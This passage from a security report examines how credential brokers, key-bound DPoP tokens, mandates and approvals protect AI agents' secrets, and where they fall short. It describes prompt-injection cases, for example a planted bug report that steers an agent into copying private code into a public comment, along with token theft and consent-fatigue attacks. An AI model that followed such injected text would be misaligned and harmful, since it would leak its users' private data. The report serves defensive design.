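The experiments are good evidence that the broker works as designed in ordinary use, but only weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker. The researchers chose the probes themselves and recognized secrets partly by their usual formats, so they could have missed one in an unusual format. They didn't test redirects, browser tools, the capture of OAuth refresh tokens or a compromised service. They also didn't try to steer a model with injected text, though they call that the most valuable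 next step.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5. With the broker, the score fell from 25 to 12 for injected instructions and from 20 to 8 for replaying a stolen long-lived token. The score for excess permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete a database can still do so when a broker sends it. The researchers make the product and based these scores on judgment, not measured risks, but reporting such a small improvement for permissions went against their own interest.

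### Tokens that need a private key

A broker hides a bearer secret that would still work for anyone who obtained it. A key-bound token removes that weakness. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define an OAuth extension for this purpose, which the IETF published as a proposed standard. If the team's code host supported it, the exchange would work as follows:

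1. The harness creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests an access token, it attaches a *proof*, a short message that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The host checks the signature, issues the access token and links the token to that public key.
4. For every later request, the harness signs a new proof. It contains the type of request (such as reading or sending data), the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token.
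5. The host checks that the signature is valid, that the proof matches this request and this token, and that its public key is the one linked to the token. If any check fails, the host refuses the request.

An outsider who copies the access token from a log can't use it. They could create their own key pair and sign a proof, but the host would reject it because the public key is not the one linked to the token. The exposure window for this thief is zero, whether the token lasts ten minutes or a month.

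A thief who copies a proof along with the token gains slightly more than one who copies only the token. The host accepts a proof for only a short time, preferably seconds or minutes, and only for one type of request at one address. It can also record each proof's number and reject a second use, although this is hard for services that run on many separate servers. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so if the host doesn't record these numbers, a thief who acts quickly could reuse the proof with different content.

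The private key also needs protection from theft, because malware can copy a key stored in a file beside the token. Storing the key in a security chip prevents it from being copied.

However, an attacker who can ask the chip to sign can still misuse the key. Fett and colleagues write that an attacker running code inside the client can obtain new proofs for as long as the client is online, and can use them from another computer. The attacker can also request proofs with future dates. Suppose an attacker controls the agent's machine for five minutes and collects proofs dated throughout the next day. Each proof contains the hash of an existing access token, so it stops working when that token expires. The attacker could keep reading the team's code for most of a day if tokens last 24 hours, but for less than ten minutes after leaving if they last 10 minutes.

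A host can close this gap as it would for the signing keys that Garratt studied, by requiring each proof to cover a recent random value it chose. Fett and colleagues advise against issuing long-lived tokens if a service skips this step. Replacing tokens often is therefore still useful even when they are bound to a key.

DPoP doesn't protect the tracker's password or the cloud service's API key, because it applies only to OAuth tokens. It also doesn't stop an agent steered by injected text. When that text leads the model to request a private file, the harness signs the proof as usual and the host accepts it.

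### The Agent Authenticator and the credential wallet

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator, which combines key-bound tokens with limits that a person sets in advance. It borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a private key that stays on their device. Each passkey works on only one website, and the browser, not the user, determines which site is asking, so a fake site can't obtain a usable signature. The Agent Authenticator likewise gives the agent a separate key for each service. The harness reads the service's address from the live connection, so a steered model can't get the authenticator to sign for a different service.

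A program outside the agent, called the authenticator, holds these keys in secure hardware. Before the agent can use them, a person signs a *mandate* with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, when the permission ends, and which actions need separate approval. At each request, the authenticator checks the mandate, then signs or refuses. If the action needs separate approval, the authenticator first sends a description to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that action. The service then checks the signature and issues a short-lived key-bound token.

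The design can also detect when a copied key is being used. Every signature includes a counter that must always increase, so if someone were using a copy elsewhere, the service would eventually receive a number no higher than the last one it accepted, and would revoke the credential.

Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of how well it works. Ganesan expects it would have contained the 2025 GitHub MCP attack, because the mandate would have limited the agent to named repositories. But a user who had approved access to all their repositories would not have had that protection. The authenticator also can't, on most desktop systems, reliably identify the program requesting a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat its check.

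*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) addresses a different case, in which one agent gives parts of a task to others. In its example, a user signs a token that lets a coordinating agent plan a trip with a budget of $5,000. The coordinator gives a flight agent a narrower token that lets it hold seats costing up to $1,500 but not buy them. Once the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the tokens for holding and issues tokens for booking, with more precise amounts. Each service checks the whole chain of tokens and refuses a request if any agent passed on more authority than it had.

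A *credential wallet* keeps the user's credentials in a separate process. When an airline asks for proof of membership, the wallet can send the proof directly to the airline and tell the agent only whether it passed. The wallet resembles a broker, except that the service receives a proof instead of the secret. Compared with Ganesan's design, the wallet proposal relies less on hardware and a person's approval and more on limits written into each token.

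The proposal doesn't clearly prevent several agents from together exceeding a budget written into their tokens. If the coordinator gave four agents tokens for $1,500 each, every token would be narrower than the original, but together they would allow $6,000 of spending. An airline sees only its own chain of tokens, so somebody has to keep a running total.

### What a steered agent can still do

All of these designs check where a request came from and where it is going, but they can't check whether the user would have wanted it. Unlike most software, an agent doesn't follow steps written in advance, as Kim and colleagues point out, so a broker has no fixed list of correct requests to check the agent's requests against.

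If a planted bug report contains instructions for the agent to copy private code into a public comment, the requests to read the code and post the comment both go to the code host, where the agent does all its normal work. A broker would add the token to both. In its advice on a sandbox for agents, NVIDIA warns that every address the agent may contact is a possible route for data to leave.

| Measure | A stranger copies a value from the agent's logs | An attacker controls the agent's machine | Injected text steers the agent |
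|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rotation | The copy works for 30 minutes on average | The attacker can take each new value | No protection |
| Broker on another machine | The copy is a useless placeholder | The attacker can send requests through the broker, but only while in control | Protects the secret, but not the data at allowed services |
| Key-bound token, with the key in hardware | The copy fails without the private key | The attacker can obtain signatures while in control, and perhaps some for later | No protection |
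| Narrow permissions and volume limits | They limit what any copy can do | They limit the harm if another machine enforces them | They limit the harm from each task |
| Human approval | It stops listed actions if the service requires the approval | The attacker still needs the person's approval | The person can refuse, if they notice |

### Limiting what the agent may do

Narrow permissions limit the kinds of harm an agent can cause. A read-only token, for example, can't delete anything. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, so that an agent carries write access only when a task needs it. A token can also name the one service that should accept it, which stops a dishonest service from using the token elsewhere. But narrow permissions need regular updates. When a task needs a new permission, the agent fails until someone adds it, and teams under pressure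 may respond by granting every permission.

Permissions usually control whether an agent may read customer records, but not how many. Volume limits cap how much data can be lost, and spending limits cap how much money. Something outside the agent has to do the counting, and a broker is well placed to do it because it handles every request. Kenney and colleagues recommend that the checking program apply fixed rules about the type of request, the exact address and the amount of data, instead of relying on the model's explanation of its actions.

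Human approval suits individual actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the production database. Kenney and colleagues list transfers, deletions, publication outside the organization, changes to permissions, bulk exports and expensive calls. The broker or authenticator should send the approval request, because a steered model could describe a harmful action as routine.

Too many requests make approval worthless. If the bug-fixing agent handles 100 tasks a day with 30 tool calls each, approving every call would mean 3,000 requests a day, and nobody would read them. Approving only deletions and publications might mean five. NIST's *Back to the Future* calls this problem consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. It mentions approving a plan for the whole task as one way to reduce the number of prompts.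 Ganesan also limits approvals to the actions listed in the mandate, but says that only user studies can show whether people read such prompts carefully.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent answers customers' questions, and the database lets it read at most 10,000 customer records an hour. An ordinary task takes up to an hour and needs fewer than 100 records. (These figures are invented.) In one case, a stranger finds the agent's credential in a log and immediately starts reading at the full rate. In another, a customer's message contains injected instructions that steer the agent for one hour-long task.

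| Arrangement | Records lost to the stranger | Records lost through the steered agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds a token that changes every hour | 5,000 on average, 10,000 at most | 10,000 |
| A broker holds the token | 0 | 10,000 |
| A broker holds the token and allows 200 records per task | 0 | 200 |

With hourly rotation, the stranger's copy of the key works for half an hour on average, long enough to read 5,000 records. The broker prevents this loss because the log contains only a placeholder, but it doesn't reduce the loss from the injected message. The limit of 200 records reduces that loss by 98% and rarely affects ordinary work.

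An attacker who can start new tasks can get around the per-task limit. Fifty injected messages would yield 10,000 records again, so the broker also needs a limit across all tasks. If the agent normally reads 2,000 records a day, the team might set that limit at 3,000 and require a person's approval to go further.

The broker's limit also applies only to requests that pass through the broker. Someone who stole the real token from the broker could query the database directly and read 10,000 records an hour. If the token changed every hour, the thief would get 5,000 records on average. If it stayed valid for 30 days and nobody noticed the theft, the thief could read 7.2 million. So the team still has good reason to rotate the token, even though the agent never sees it.

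### What platforms and standards bodies offer

By late 2026, several large platforms offered brokers. Anthropic's vaults were in beta for the agents it hosts, and it recommends the same pattern to customers who run its coding agent on their own machines. OpenAI provides "domain secrets" for the containers in which its models run commands. The model receives a name such as $API_KEY, and a separate program inserts the real value only in requests to approved addresses. These containers have no outside network access until an administrator lists the addresses they may contact, and OpenAI warns that injected instructions could still cause data to be sent to any of them.

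Google has gone further by combining key-bound tokens with daily certificate replacement. Google Cloud gives each agent on its platform a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically, and ties the agent's access tokens for Google's services to that certificate. Agents use DPoP for connections beyond Google's gateway. Google made this system generally available for one of its agent platforms, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*, but announced its store for outside credentials only as a preview. Google promises that an agent can never read a user's credentials when it works with both the gateway and Gemini Enterprise. For other outside tools, Google's documentation describes the agent retrieving the API key or token, so a team should check whether the secret enters the agent's environment.

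AWS's credential store for agents releases each credential only to the agent and user that first obtained it. This stops one customer's agent from using another customer's credentials, but a manipulated agent can still use its own.

Formal guidance is less advanced. NIST argues against static API keys and broad access, and says short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. It recommends tokens with narrow permissions for one named service, and considers DPoP effective against many kinds of token theft. For consumers, it notes that the FIDO Alliance, which develops passkey standards, is in the early stages of looking at ways to link an agent's credentials to its user.

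NIST has not yet finished detailed instructions for building such systems. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on what the project should cover.
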